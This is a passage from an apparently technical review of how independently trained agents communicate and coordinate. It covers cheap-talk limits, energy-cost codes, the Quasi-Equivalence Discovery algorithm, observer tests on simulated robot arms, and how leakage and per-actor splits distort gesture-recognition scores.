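| MEP and ScaPT | Self-play agents in two-player Hanabi, with about 16 of 25 points | Lower scores in five-player games |
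| Cross-Environment Cooperation | New seeds on some Overcooked layouts | Weak on Counter Circuit despite much longer training |
| Specialists chosen by inferred type | New agents from the procedure that produced the pool | No test with people or other training methods |
| State blocking | New seeds, other training methods and people in Overcooked | Settings tuned for each layout; players see the whole state |
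| Language models with a shared principle | Different language models in the cat/dog game | Stops them from forming useful conventions during play |

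## When an intent can be signalled to a stranger

A robot that meets a stranger in the corridor can slow down, and Alice can reveal the animal in the cat/dog game. A plain referential game has no such fallback, because the actor can only send a message and the receiver can only guess. Their success therefore depends on whether the task gives them a reason to connect a particular message with a particular intent.

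### Why cheap talk fails between strangers

Suppose an actor has K free messages, and intent g comes up with probability p(g). Since every shuffled version of a code is equally likely to come out of another training run, a stranger's message for g may be any of the K messages with equal probability. If a receiver reads n_g of the messages as g, its expected accuracy with a stranger is

$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_g p(g)\,\frac{n_g}{K}\;\le\;\max_g p(g)$$

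The numbers n_g add up to K, so the sum is a weighted average of the frequencies and can't exceed the largest of them. A receiver reaches this limit only by ignoring the messages and always guessing the most common intent.

With strangers, receivers trained in self-play usually do worse than a receiver that always guesses the most likely intent. Suppose there are three intents, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182, and three free messages. A self-play receiver reads one message as each intent, so it decodes a third of a stranger's messages correctly on average, while a receiver that always guesses A is right 54.5% of the time.

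The limit applies to any receiver that gets only one message from a new actor, even if the receiver has practised with thousands of others.

### Compatible agents that convey nothing

This seems to conflict with Forkel and colleagues' theorem that a strong enough entropy bonus leads every training run to the same policy. The theorem covers every finite Dec-POMDP, including a referential game with free messages, so agents from separate runs should be perfectly compatible in that game.

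Symmetry-equivariant agents do as well with a stranger as with their own partner, but only because they don't communicate. The policy in the theorem is symmetry-equivariant, so it must stay the same when any two messages are swapped. For every intent, the actor must therefore send any two messages equally often, which means it sends each of the K messages with probability 1/K. The message carries no information about the intent, so the receiver does best by guessing the most common intent. Its accuracy then equals the majority-class baseline, both with its own partner and with a stranger.

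Making the actor choose greedily after training doesn't help. Forkel and colleagues define the greedy policy to split ties evenly, and here all the messages are tied. In a real program, tiny numerical errors would break the ties, and the actor might use a separate message for each intent. But that mapping would have arisen by chance in one run, and the receiver would still have learned to ignore messages.

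Other-Play gives the same result, because shuffling the messages in every training game removes any link between message and intent. Both methods can make strangers compatible, but strangers can communicate only if the messages differ in a way both sides can identify.

### Unequal costs and unequal frequencies

Some messages can take more energy to send than others, as with a robot's movements, and some intents can come up more often than others. Bullard and colleagues (2020) proposed combining these two facts. An actor that wants to save energy should signal its most common intent with the message that takes the least energy.

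The probabilities of A, B and C above follow Zipf's law, in which the second most frequent item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern. Suppose the three messages now cost 1, 2 and 3 units of energy, and that the agents' return is

$$J=\sum_g p(g)\left[\Pr(\text{correct}\mid g)-w\,C(m_g)\right]$$

where C(m_g) is the cost of the message for intent g and w is the weight of energy in the reward. There are six ways to give each intent its own message. All six allow a trained receiver to decode everything, so they differ only in average cost. The last column of the table shows how many of the actor's messages a stranger would decode if it had learned the cheapest code.

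| Cost of the message for A, B, C | Average cost | Average cost if A, B and C were equally frequent | Decoded by a stranger with the cheapest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.64 | 2 | 100% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1.73 | 2 | 55% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1.91 | 2 | 18% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2.09 | 2 | 0% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2.27 | 2 | 0% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2.36 | 2 | 27% |

The code that gives the cheapest message to the commonest intent costs 1.64 on average, and the reverse code costs 2.36. In general, if intent a is more frequent than intent b but has the more expensive message, exchanging their messages saves

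$$\big(p(a)-p(b)\big)\big(C(m_a)-C(m_b)\big)>0$$

An actor can keep swapping signals between intents until more frequent intents have signals that take less effort. If no two signals take the same effort and no two intents are equally frequent, only one code meets this condition, so two designers who both find the best code will find the same one.

If the frequencies are equal, the first factor is zero and every assignment costs 2. If the costs are equal, the second factor is zero. In either case, all six codes are again equally good, so strangers need both the frequencies and the costs to differ.

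The two designers don't have to agree on w, because the code in the first row is best for any w between 0 and 0.5, as long as a correct guess is worth 1. Above 0.5, sending a separate message for C uses more energy than a correct guess is worth, so the best code no longer distinguishes all three intents. But the designers do need the same frequencies. If one of them trains robots in a place where B is more common than A, those robots will use the message that takes the least energy for B.

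The cost also has to be part of the reward. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review of learned communication, reports that neural actors, unlike people, don't use shorter messages for frequent meanings by default. They use the full length available because longer messages are easier for the receiver to tell apart. Penalizing long messages produces the human pattern. Bullard and colleagues distinguish costs that the environment imposes on everyone from penalties that a designer adds to help training. Agents that have never met can rely on such a penalty only if both their designers added it.

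Agents have to find the lowest-energy code by changing the actor and receiver together, as self-play does. They can't find it by starting from a naive partner and reasoning upwards, a point Bullard and colleagues (2021) make about cognitive hierarchies. A naive actor sends messages at random, so the receiver has nothing to interpret, and an actor that expects the receiver to ignore it has no reason to signal. Off-belief learning with a random base policy would get stuck in the same way. Its receiver would always guess A, and its actor would favour low-energy messages equally for every intent.

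### Messages that cost the same

The ambiguity returns if some messages have equal costs. If the example had a second message of cost 1, the actor could choose between 1a, 1b, 2 and 3. The best self-play codes would use 1a and 1b for A and B, and 2 for C. Their average cost would be only 1.18, but there would be two of them, one with A on 1a and B on 1b and one with the reverse.

Two strangers choose the same version half the time. When they choose different versions, the receiver swaps A and B and decodes only C correctly. Their average accuracy is therefore about 0.59.

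The extra message saves energy for agents that trained together but makes coordination worse for strangers. Strangers do better if they treat 1a and 1b as a single signal. The actor can then use either one for A, the message with energy 2 for B and the message with energy 3 for C. This raises the average energy back to 1.64, but every receiver that follows the same rule decodes every message. This rule is also the Other-Play solution if the designer supplies the symmetry that swaps 1a and 1b.

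Bullard and colleagues (2020) call this problem action degeneracy, after the physics term for different states with the same energy. They expect it to be worse for a robot that signals by moving, because many visibly different movements use similar amounts of energy.

### Experiments with five intents

Bullard and colleagues tested the idea with five intents whose frequencies followed Zipf's law: about 0.44, 0.22, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.09. In one task, the actor had ten messages, each requiring a different amount of energy. In the other, it had 17 messages across five energy levels, one at the lowest level and four at each of the others. They trained agents for each task with and without the energy penalty. The table shows average cross-play accuracy.

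| Task | Unequal frequencies only | Unequal frequencies and costs | Always guessing the commonest intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 messages, 10 cost levels | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 17 messages, 5 cost levels | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Without costs, strangers did about as badly as the permutation argument predicts. The formula gives 0.20 for a receiver that assigns the same number of messages to each intent. Adding costs improved cross-play in both tasks, but the average rose above the baseline only in the ten-message task. In the 17-message task, a receiver would have been right more often by ignoring the actor.

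The ten-message task has only one best code, so in theory strangers could have communicated perfectly. Agents scored 0.97 on this task in self-play, with or without costs, but averaged 0.58 with strangers. Scores varied widely between pairings, with a standard deviation of 0.22, and all the pairings came from only five pairs of agents. Agents probably did worse with strangers because training often stopped at a code that was good but not the best. If an actor has swapped the messages for the two rarest intents, correcting the mistake saves only about 0.02 units of energy for each unit of difference in cost. The actor has to change two messages, and the receiver has to change how it reads both. Making any one of these changes alone causes errors, so small training steps may never reach the best code.

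An actor with such a code loses almost nothing with its own partner but can lose a lot with a stranger. In the three-intent example, the second-best code uses only 0.09 units more energy than the best one, but a stranger using the best code decodes just 55% of the messages sent in the second-best.

### Quasi-Equivalence Discovery

Other-Play could handle messages of equal cost if the designer knew which ones were interchangeable. In a small game the designer can read this off the list of costs, but finding all the symmetries of a large task is computationally hard. Bullard and colleagues (2021) noticed that an algorithm doesn't need all of them. It needs only those that turn one good policy into another, incompatible one, and it can find these by comparing the policies that separate training runs produce. Their algorithm, Quasi-Equivalence Discovery (QED), does this as follows:

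1. **Train policies.** Train a set of joint policies with Other-Play, using the relabellings found so far. At the start, the only relabelling is the one that changes nothing, so this is ordinary self-play.
2. **Fit mappings.** For every two of these policies, search for a relabelling of messages and observations that makes one behave like the other.
3. **Keep the good fits.** If the remaining mismatch is small enough, add the relabelling to the list.
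4. **Retrain and repeat.** Go back to step 1 with the longer list. Stop when the policies score about as well with one another as with their own partners.

The mismatch between policies πᵢ and πⱼ under a relabelling φ is

$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_i}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_i(a\mid\tau)\,\big\|\,\pi_j(\phi(a)\mid\phi(\tau))\big)\right]$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. The average runs over the situations τ that arise when πᵢ plays.

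The task with 17 messages shows why the algorithm has to repeat. If every self-play run found a best code, each would assign the single lowest-cost message to the most common intent and the other four intents to the four messages at the next cost level, in any of 4! = 24 orders. By comparing these runs, the algorithm would identify those four messages as interchangeable.

After retraining, only one intent could use that level, and the remaining three would move up to the third level. They could again use its four messages in any order, so the algorithm would need another round of comparison. This would continue until each intent had its own cost level, with more common intents on lower levels.

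### What the experiments found

Bullard and colleagues used the same two tasks with simple agents, whose networks had no hidden layers. They calculated the direction of each training step exactly instead of estimating it from sampled games. The table shows the average accuracy of ten pairs of agents for each method. "Best runs only" means they kept only the top 10% of the self-play policies.

| Method | 10 messages: own partner | 10 messages: stranger | 17 messages: own partner | 17 messages: stranger |
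|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest intent | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Self-play | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, best runs only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-Play with the true symmetries | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| QED | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

With 17 messages, QED agents scored 0.93 with strangers, compared with 0.24 for self-play agents. QED matched Other-Play given the true symmetries, which is good evidence that it found the relabellings that mattered. With their own partners, QED agents scored only 0.02 less than self-play agents.

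With ten messages, keeping only the best runs raised cross-play from 0.42 to 0.96, as high as QED. This supports the explanation that imperfect training caused most of the failures on that task. A designer can select runs this way without knowing anything about the stranger, because the selection uses only the scores that agents get with their own partners.

With 17 messages, the same selection raised cross-play from 0.24 to 0.57. This is close to the 0.58 expected if every agent used a best self-play code. Strangers would always agree on the most common intent, which accounts for 0.44 of the rounds. They would agree on each of the other four a quarter of the time by chance, which adds 0.56/4 = 0.14. Selecting better runs can't improve on this, because the remaining runs are equally good and still incompatible. QED also relies on near-optimal policies, so the gain from 0.57 to 0.93 is a better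 measure of what its mappings contribute than the gain from 0.24 to 0.93.

The team then removed the costs, the unequal frequencies or both from the 17-message task and trained QED agents again.

| Condition | Equal frequencies | Unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest intent | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| QED with free messages | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| QED with costly messages | 0.20 | 0.93 |

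QED was useful only when both facts were present. In the other three conditions, the algorithm treated all messages as interchangeable, and its agents stopped signalling. With free messages and unequal frequencies, for instance, agents did equally well with partners and strangers but conveyed nothing. The stopping rule in step 4 can't detect this failure because it checks only whether the two scores match.

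The score of 0.27 is lower than the 0.44 that a receiver would get by always guessing the commonest intent. The reason is that Bullard and colleagues measured how much probability the receiver gave to the correct intent. They also trained it with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, so a receiver without information should guess each intent as often as it occurs. It then gives the correct intent an average probability of

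$$\sum_g p(g)^2\approx 0.28$$

which is almost exactly the measured score. If the receiver had always chosen its most probable guess, it would have reached the baseline of 0.44.

### Wrong mappings from poor policies

QED assumes that its training policies are close to optimal. Bullard and colleagues warn that poor policies can lead it to accept false symmetries. In the three-intent example, suppose one run finds the best code, with costs 1, 2 and 3 for A, B and C, and another stops at the second-best code, with costs 1, 3 and 2. Swapping the messages of cost 2 and 3 turns one code into the other exactly, so the mismatch L is zero and QED adds this false symmetry to its list.

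But the two messages are not interchangeable, because one carries a larger penalty. L can't reveal the mistake, since it compares only the policies' behaviour, not their rewards. When QED retrains with this swap, the receiver can no longer use the difference between the two messages. That leaves the agents two usable signals for three intents, so their accuracy can't exceed 0.545 + 0.273, or about 0.82, even with their own partners.

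A stricter limit on the mismatch wouldn't prevent this, but discarding weaker policies first would help. Even then, the second-best code gives the agents only slightly less return than the best one. With energy weighted at 0.3, the value Bullard and colleagues used in training, using 0.09 more energy would lower the agents' return by less than 0.03.

The method in *Expected Return Symmetries* selects relabellings that preserve returns instead of ones that match behaviour. The false swap would fail an exact version of this test because it lowers the return of the best code, but a tolerant version might accept it. In Hanabi, policies trained with the learned relabellings scored 23.59 on average on the Other-Play objective, and relabelled versions of them scored 23.34, so the relabellings nearly preserved returns.

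The paper also describes a second search, used for Overcooked, that looks for a relabelling that makes two trained policies work well together. This search would accept the false swap, since the swap makes the two codes fully compatible. The paper acknowledges that the method's success depends heavily on the policies it learns from.

*Expected Return Symmetries* presents its method as the first symmetry-based one to improve zero-shot coordination without prior knowledge of the environment. However, QED had already learned symmetries from trained policies, in a game with only five intents. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still describes Other-Play as limited by the need to know the symmetries in advance.

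### Other facts that strangers can share

Free messages can work between strangers if the actor can first demonstrate its code. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) studied a game with three items and five symbols. The actor and receiver first see all three items, one at a time, and the actor sends a symbol with each. The actor then sees one item again, this time hidden from the receiver, and sends a final symbol. The receiver has to name the item.

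Agents trained in the ordinary way ignored the demonstration and memorised a fixed code. Their accuracy with strangers was 0.39, not much better than the 0.33 expected from guessing. Cope and Schoots then shuffled the five symbols before every training game, a form of Other-Play. This forced the receiver to learn the code from the demonstration instead of memorising it, and accuracy with strangers rose to 0.96.

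Another method randomly replaced each of the actor's symbols with probability 0.3, which raised accuracy to 0.98. When the program replaced every symbol, accuracy fell to 0.49 because the actor never learned to choose distinct symbols itself.

After a demonstration, the final symbol can mean "the item that went with this symbol before". That relation stays the same however the symbols are relabelled, so both agents can use it without having agreed on a code. This is consistent with the permutation argument, which concerns a single message from a stranger.

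A message can also resemble its intent. In *Drawing with Strangers* (2026), the actor draws a sketch instead of choosing an arbitrary symbol. The paper measures how well separately trained groups understand one another's sketches, and attributes success across groups to training in larger populations. The permutation argument doesn't apply directly to sketches, because drawings of different objects aren't interchangeable if both sides can recognise what they depict.

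Language models can also use the wording of a task. Hayler and colleagues tested models on Hint–Guess, a game in which players can infer a hint's meaning from how it relates to the available options. For example, a player may reason that its partner would have given a different hint to mean something else. Models that chose each move themselves did about as well as people and used the same strategies, but programs written by models did poorly because they relied on arbitrary rules such as alphabetical order or an item's position in a list.

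Models can also overestimate what they share with a partner. In the cat/dog game, GPT-5.2 revealed the animal about 75% of the time when it played Alice, but only about 5% of the time after the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy of itself. Instead, it turned the light on for both animals, so its partner couldn't tell from the light which animal it was.

Two facts that would each help agents coordinate on their own can also conflict. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, players had to choose the same lever. One lever gave a slightly higher reward than the others, 1.01, and a different lever had a big red arrow. Programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while those written by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher reward, so the two could not coordinate. Message costs and intent frequencies don't conflict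 in this way, because they enter the same reward and together favour one code.

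## Testing an external observer on unseen actors

If every actor uses its lowest-energy movement for its most common intent, an external observer could learn this pattern from some actors and use it to read others. Bullard and colleagues tested this in the main experiment of their 2020 paper, using simulated robot arms instead of a short list of messages.

### Ten robot arms and a fresh observer

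Each agent controls an arm with four joints that can only rotate. The agent has two neural networks, an actor that moves the arm and a receiver that decodes movements. The actor gets an intent, such as "yes", "no" or "turn left", and the current position of the joints. At each of five time steps, it sets how fast every joint turns around three axes. The program adds random noise to mimic the imprecision of real motors and cameras, then computes the arm's next position. After the last step, the receiver predicts the intent.

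Both networks learn by reducing the same loss:

$$L=-\log p(g\mid\tau)+w\sum_{t}\left\lVert I\,(\omega_t-\omega_{t-1})\right\rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction loss, which is small if the receiver gives a high probability p to the true intent g after seeing the movement τ. The second term is the energy loss, with weight w. ω_t holds the speeds of all the joints at step t, and I is their moment of inertia, or resistance to changes in speed. A joint adds to this term when it speeds up, slows down or reverses, but not while it turns at a steady speed. The intents again follow Zipf's law.

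With ten intents, the actors communicated almost perfectly with their own receivers, but not with those of other agents. Unequal frequencies helped somewhat, but no combination of frequencies and energy loss was enough. Bullard and colleagues therefore tested an observer that watches several actors:

1. **Train the actors.** Train ten agents separately, each actor with its own receiver.
2. **Freeze them.** The actors learn nothing more, so they can't adapt to the observer.
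3. **Split them.** Assign eight actors to the training set and two to the test set.
4. **Start an observer.** Give a new network random initial values.
5. **Train the observer.** In each round, every training actor produces 1,024 movements. The observer guesses their intents and learns from the correct answers.
6. **Test it.** In the same round, the observer decodes 1,024 movements from each of the two test actors, without learning from them.

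The procedure ran for 500 rounds with two or five intents and for 1,000 with ten, although the scores levelled off after about 100 rounds. In 500 rounds, the observer saw about four million movements from only eight actors.

### What the observer could read

The team compared giving the observer the whole movement, which takes well over a hundred numbers to describe, with giving it only the movement's energy, a single number.

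They also tried pretraining the actors, which learned to move with as little energy as possible for every intent before learning to communicate. The aim was to start all intents at a similar energy level, so that the actors would have less reordering to do later.

The published results also distinguish between "training input" and "test input", but the paper is ambiguous about what training input means. It is most likely what the receivers saw while the actors were learning, and the table follows that interpretation. It could also mean what the external observer saw while it was learning, but the paper plots an actor's energy use separately for each training input, which would make little sense if the actors were already frozen. The first interpretation also fits the paper's introduction, which describes a set-up in which agents used whole movements in self-play and the external observer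 used only energy.

| Intents | Always guessing the commonest | Receivers had trained on | Observer sees movement | Observer sees movement, actors pretrained | Observer sees energy | Observer sees energy, actors pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | Movements | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.67 | Energy | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.996 | 0.9995 |
| 5 | 0.44 | Movements | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
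| 5 | 0.44 | Energy | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.34 | Movements | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.34 | Energy | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

With two intents, an observer that saw only the energy could read unseen actors almost perfectly. With five, it scored up to 0.77, well above the baseline of 0.44. With ten, it clearly beat the baseline only if the actors had been pretrained. An observer that saw whole movements did no better than the baseline in almost every condition.

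An observer that sees the whole movement could in principle work out the energy loss, which depends only on the joints' speeds. But many other features also distinguish the intents of the eight training actors, such as which way one of them bends its elbow. A network can reduce its training loss with any of these features, and nothing in its training indicates which ones unseen actors share. In one condition with five intents, the observer scored 0.12, far below what it would have scored by guessing. It had probably learned habits of the training actors that indicated different intents in the test actors.

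The actors must therefore share a structure that links behaviour to intent, and the observer must find it. Sharing this structure requires each actor's energy to reliably indicate its intent, which Bullard and colleagues express as high mutual information between energy and intent. The actors must also rank the intents by energy in the same order, since an observer would misread an actor that reversed it.

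Judging from the training records, actors seem to have achieved this only in part. The most common of the five intents nearly always had the lowest energy. The rarest intents, whose order affects the loss least, kept swapping places during training and were often in the wrong order. If an unseen actor has swapped the two rarest intents, an observer that knows the correct order will decode only 80% of its movements correctly.

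With five intents and no pretraining, actors whose receivers saw only energy were harder to read (0.52) than actors whose receivers saw whole movements (0.76), even though training receivers on energy alone forces the actors to use it. The paper's introduction offers a likely reason. If energy is the only signal, two intents can't swap energy levels without passing through a stage where they have the same energy and the receiver confuses them. A receiver that sees the whole movement can still tell them apart at that stage.

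### Where the paper's text and tables disagree

According to the introduction, pretraining left accuracy on ten intents at about 0.34 when receivers had trained on energy alone. In the corresponding table, accuracy for that condition is 0.34 only when the observer sees whole movements, and 0.55 when the observer, like the receivers, sees energy. The introduction describes pretraining with whole-movement receivers as the combination that works, with a score of 0.56. According to the table, both kinds of receiver led to nearly the same result, and the improvement came from pretraining.

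According to the text, an observer given whole movements also cannot beat the baseline, and pretraining does not help it. However, with ten intents and receivers trained on movements, the observer's score rose from 0.19 to 0.41 after pretraining, above the baseline of 0.34. This may be a real effect, but with two test actors it could easily be luck.

Bullard and colleagues relied on cross-play in their 2021 paper. The observer test is still useful for any kind of actor, but it needs a more careful design to be convincing. Much of the relevant experience comes from researchers who train programs to recognise human gestures and activities, where each person is in effect an actor with their own habits.

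### Splitting by actor, not by recording

Bullard and colleagues put all of an actor's movements in either the training set or the test set. A common alternative is to pool all recordings and test on a random tenth. If each actor holds the arm in its own way, an observer tested like this can identify who is moving and apply the code it learned for that actor. It could then score 100% even if no two actors shared any part of their codes.

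Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give the example of a program that must diagnose Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If the test person is missing from the training data, the program gets about half the cases right, because the slow healthy person's speed falls between those of the two patients. If the training data include nine of the slow healthy person's ten recordings, the program can classify the tenth with certainty by recognising the person rather than the disease, because nobody else walks at 0.4 metres per second.

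They measured the effect on smartphone recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and sitting. When they split the recordings at random, the error rate was about 2% regardless of how many people the data covered. When they tested on new people, the error was 27% with data from two people and fell to between 7% and 9% with data from 30. In a simulation, they also compared both estimates with the true error on more new people, and splitting by person came much closer.

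Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019), in *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, found that how much random splitting inflates scores depends on the classifier. In data from 17 people doing 33 fitness exercises, it inflated the scores of two flexible classifiers by about 10% on average, and by 16% if the recordings overlapped in time. Two simpler classifiers scored about the same with or without random splitting. One of the flexible classifiers labels a new recording by finding the most similar stored ones, which often come from the same person. A random split can therefore favour the observer that is best at recognising individuals.

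Such mistakes are common. Saeb and colleagues reviewed studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes and found that almost half had split the data by recording. These mistakes are a form of leakage, in which test information reaches a model during training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields.

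*On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (Varga, 2026) examines a system that lets rescue drones recognise ten gestures, with a published accuracy above 99%. The system's developers recorded six people and randomly chose 10% of the data for testing. A tenth of six people is less than one person, so the same people must have appeared in both the training and test data. The published accuracy therefore can't show how well the system would recognise a stranger's gestures, although Varga's argument doesn't establish how much lower that accuracy would be.

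The same care applies to any data used to choose between versions of an observer. *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) describes models that decode electrical brain activity. On new samples from people in the training data, their accuracy ranged from 69% to 100% across six datasets, but it fell to chance on new people. A researcher choosing a model by its score on familiar people would not have detected this failure.

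Choosing settings by the score on the test actors is also a mistake, because the choice then depends on the test answers. A sound design needs separate groups of actors for training, for choosing settings and for the final test. Bullard and colleagues tested their observer after every round, so reporting only the best round would have broken this rule. The effect would probably have been small, because the scores soon levelled off.

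### How much is lost with unseen people

Several recent projects have measured both scores, usually by leave-one-subject-out testing. Researchers train a model on everyone except one person, test it on that person, and repeat this for each person.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a simpler version, holding out 6 of 36 signers together. *Hand Gesture Recognition from Doppler Radar Signals Using Echo State Networks* (2026) covers two sets of radar recordings, Soli and Dop-NET. In *XMTC* (2025), a program classifies a hand's reaching movement before it is complete. *Towards an End-To-End System for Real-Time Gesture Recognition from Surface Vibrations* (2026) uses the vibrations that taps and swipes cause in a surface.

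| Behaviour | Familiar people | Unseen people |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla signs in images | 96.4% | 85.2% |
| Radar gestures, Soli | 98.5% | 92.6% |
| Radar gestures, Dop-NET | 98.0% | About 60% |
| Early part of a reaching movement | 71.1% | 60.6% |
| Taps and swipes from vibrations | Up to 94.1% | Above 93% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. In the radar experiments, for example, the scores for familiar people come from new recording sessions, and on Soli the two scores come from different classifiers. But the rows show that the loss can range from almost nothing to more than a third of the score. People probably tap in similar ways, whereas they evidently vary a lot in how they make the Dop-NET gestures. Subtracting a standard amount from a score on familiar actors therefore can't predict the score on unseen ones.

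The loss can change which method looks best. *Rethinking Sign Language Translation* (Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues, 2025) tested three programs that translate sign language into text, using German weather forecasts signed by nine people. It scored the translations from 0 to 100 with BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences match a reference translation.

| Program | Familiar signers | Unseen signers, average | Unseen signers, range |
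|---|---|---|---|
| SignCL | 22.74 | 4.18 | 2.58–5.43 |
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.44 | 10.53 | 3.59–17.30 |
| GASLT | 15.74 | 10.24 | 7.94–13.38 |

SignCL was the best program with familiar signers and by far the worst with unseen ones. It often produced stock phrases from weather broadcasts that had little to do with what the person was signing. An external observer could fail in a similar way if it learned which intents are common and mostly ignored the actor.

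### Scores for each actor

The ranges in the last table are as informative as the averages. The abstract of the sign-language paper gives GFSLT-VLP's unseen score as 3.59, but this is one signer's score, and the average is almost three times as high. The highest score, 17.30, also comes from one signer, who had only 47 test videos. If Artiaga and colleagues had held out two signers, as Bullard and colleagues held out two actors, GFSLT-VLP's average could have been anywhere from 5.1 to 15.6, depending on which two they picked.

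Average accuracy can also hide an improvement in consistency between people. *Conservative Subject Invariant EMG-based Gesture Recognition* (2026) describes a way to recognise gestures from the electrical activity of muscles while discouraging the network from identifying the person. On a dataset of ten people, the main benefit was more consistent accuracy. The standard deviation between people fell from 6.06 to 1.23 percentage points, and accuracy for the hardest person was more than 13 points higher than in published results.

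For the robot arms, the published tables give only averages. A score of 0.77 with five intents could mean that the observer reads both unseen actors moderately well, or that it reads one at 0.97 and the other at 0.57. These results would call for different remedies. In the first case, the observer needs to learn the actors' shared code better, while in the second, some actors use a different code.

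More movements per actor can't make up for too few actors, just as extra games can't in cross-play. 1,024 movements already bring the standard error of one actor's score down to about 1.3 percentage points when the true accuracy is 77%.

### How many actors to hold out

Suppose 30% of training runs produce actors with a code the observer can't read. If researchers hold out two actors, both would be readable in 49% of experiments (0.7²), and the observer would appear to work with everyone. In another 9%, both would be unreadable and the method would look useless. With 20 held-out actors, the probability of seeing no failures is about 0.08% (0.7²⁰).

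The same reasoning gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test without failures. If a share f of all actors is unreadable, n randomly chosen actors are all readable with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Held-out actors, all readable | Chance of this result if 30% of actors are unreadable | Highest failure rate still plausible |
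|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 78% |
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 14% |
| 59 | Practically zero | 5% |

An observer could therefore score perfectly on two unseen actors and still fail on more than three quarters of the population they came from. To apply the formula, researchers must decide before the test what counts as a failure, such as a score no better than the majority-class baseline.

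The ten arms could have provided more evidence with little extra work. Two actors can be chosen from ten in 45 ways, and a leave-one-out design would have tested every actor once, with a new observer for each. *Drawing with Strangers* goes further in the related case of receivers that meet unfamiliar actors, reporting results for 16 separately trained groups, or 240 combinations of one group drawing and another interpreting. With ten pictures to choose from, guessing would succeed 10% of the time. When each group had 256 agents and the pictures were handwritten digits, average accuracy between groups was 0.898 but the median was 0.974. Most combinations thus worked almost perfectly and a minority did much worse, a pattern that an average over two groups could easily have hidden.

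As in a cross-play matrix, the scores in both designs are not independent, because the 240 combinations share 16 groups and leave-one-out observers share most of their training actors. *Too Good To Be True* (2023), a paper on recognising everyday activities, also cautions that leave-one-out results can be unrealistic when there are few people, who may happen to perform the activities in similar or unusual ways. For simulated arms, the simplest remedy is to train more actors.

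### How many actors to learn from

The number of training actors also affects what the observer learns. An observer trained on eight actors can learn a separate code for each, which may be easier than finding what they have in common. With hundreds of actors, separate codes become harder to learn and a shared feature becomes more useful.

The largest test of this kind comes from Meta. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes a wristband that detects gestures and handwriting from muscle activity. The researchers first trained a separate gesture model for each of 100 people. Of these people, 98 got better results from their own model than from any of the other 99. The researchers found no obvious clusters of similar people, and nobody whose model worked well for everyone else.

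They then trained single models on data from many people, up to several thousand for some tasks. The error on unseen people fell as a power law with the number of training participants. The largest models recognised gestures and handwriting with more than 90% accuracy. A test with only a few training participants would have suggested that muscle signals differ too much between people for a model to read them in someone new.

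So a failure with eight training actors is hard to interpret. The actors may have no shared code, or the observer may have seen too few actors to find one. Researchers can check by training observers on, say, 8, 32 and 128 actors and testing each on the same unseen actors. If accuracy stays at the baseline for all of them, it is less likely that the actors share a code this kind of observer can find.

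It also helps to know how readable an actor is to an observer that has seen it before. *SplashNet* (2025) discusses a system that works out what people type from the muscle activity at their wrists. An earlier model got 51.8% of characters wrong with new users, but only about 7% after some training on a user's own data. The signals therefore contained nearly all the necessary information, and the errors with new users came mostly from differences between people's signals. For the robot arms, the actors' own receivers provide the same check. Their scores were close to perfect, so an observer's failure can't be due to movements that are impossible to tell apart.

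### What a score above the baseline can mean

Because some intents are more frequent than others, an observer can score well by reading only the common ones. An observer that recognised the two most common intents and guessed the third most common for everything else would be right 80% of the time with five intents and 63% of the time with ten. The best scores in the robot-arm experiment, 0.77 and 0.56, are clearly above the majority-class baseline, but an observer could reach them without decoding any rare intent.

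Scoring each intent separately would show the difference. If every intent counts equally, the imaginary observer scores only 60% with five intents and 30% with ten, while one that always gives the most common answer scores 20% and 10%. Gesture researchers often use a similar measure, macro-F1, which scores each gesture on both misses and false alarms, then averages the scores.

A score can also be far above chance and still too low to be useful. *A Montage-Agnostic Encoder for Calibration-Light Cross-User Gesture Recognition from Surface Electromyography* (2026) reports that a program scored a macro-F1 of 0.105 on 52 hand gestures made by people who were not in its training data. Random guessing would give about 0.02, so the program had learned something that carries over between people, but not enough for anyone to control a device with it.

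### Handing the observer the key feature

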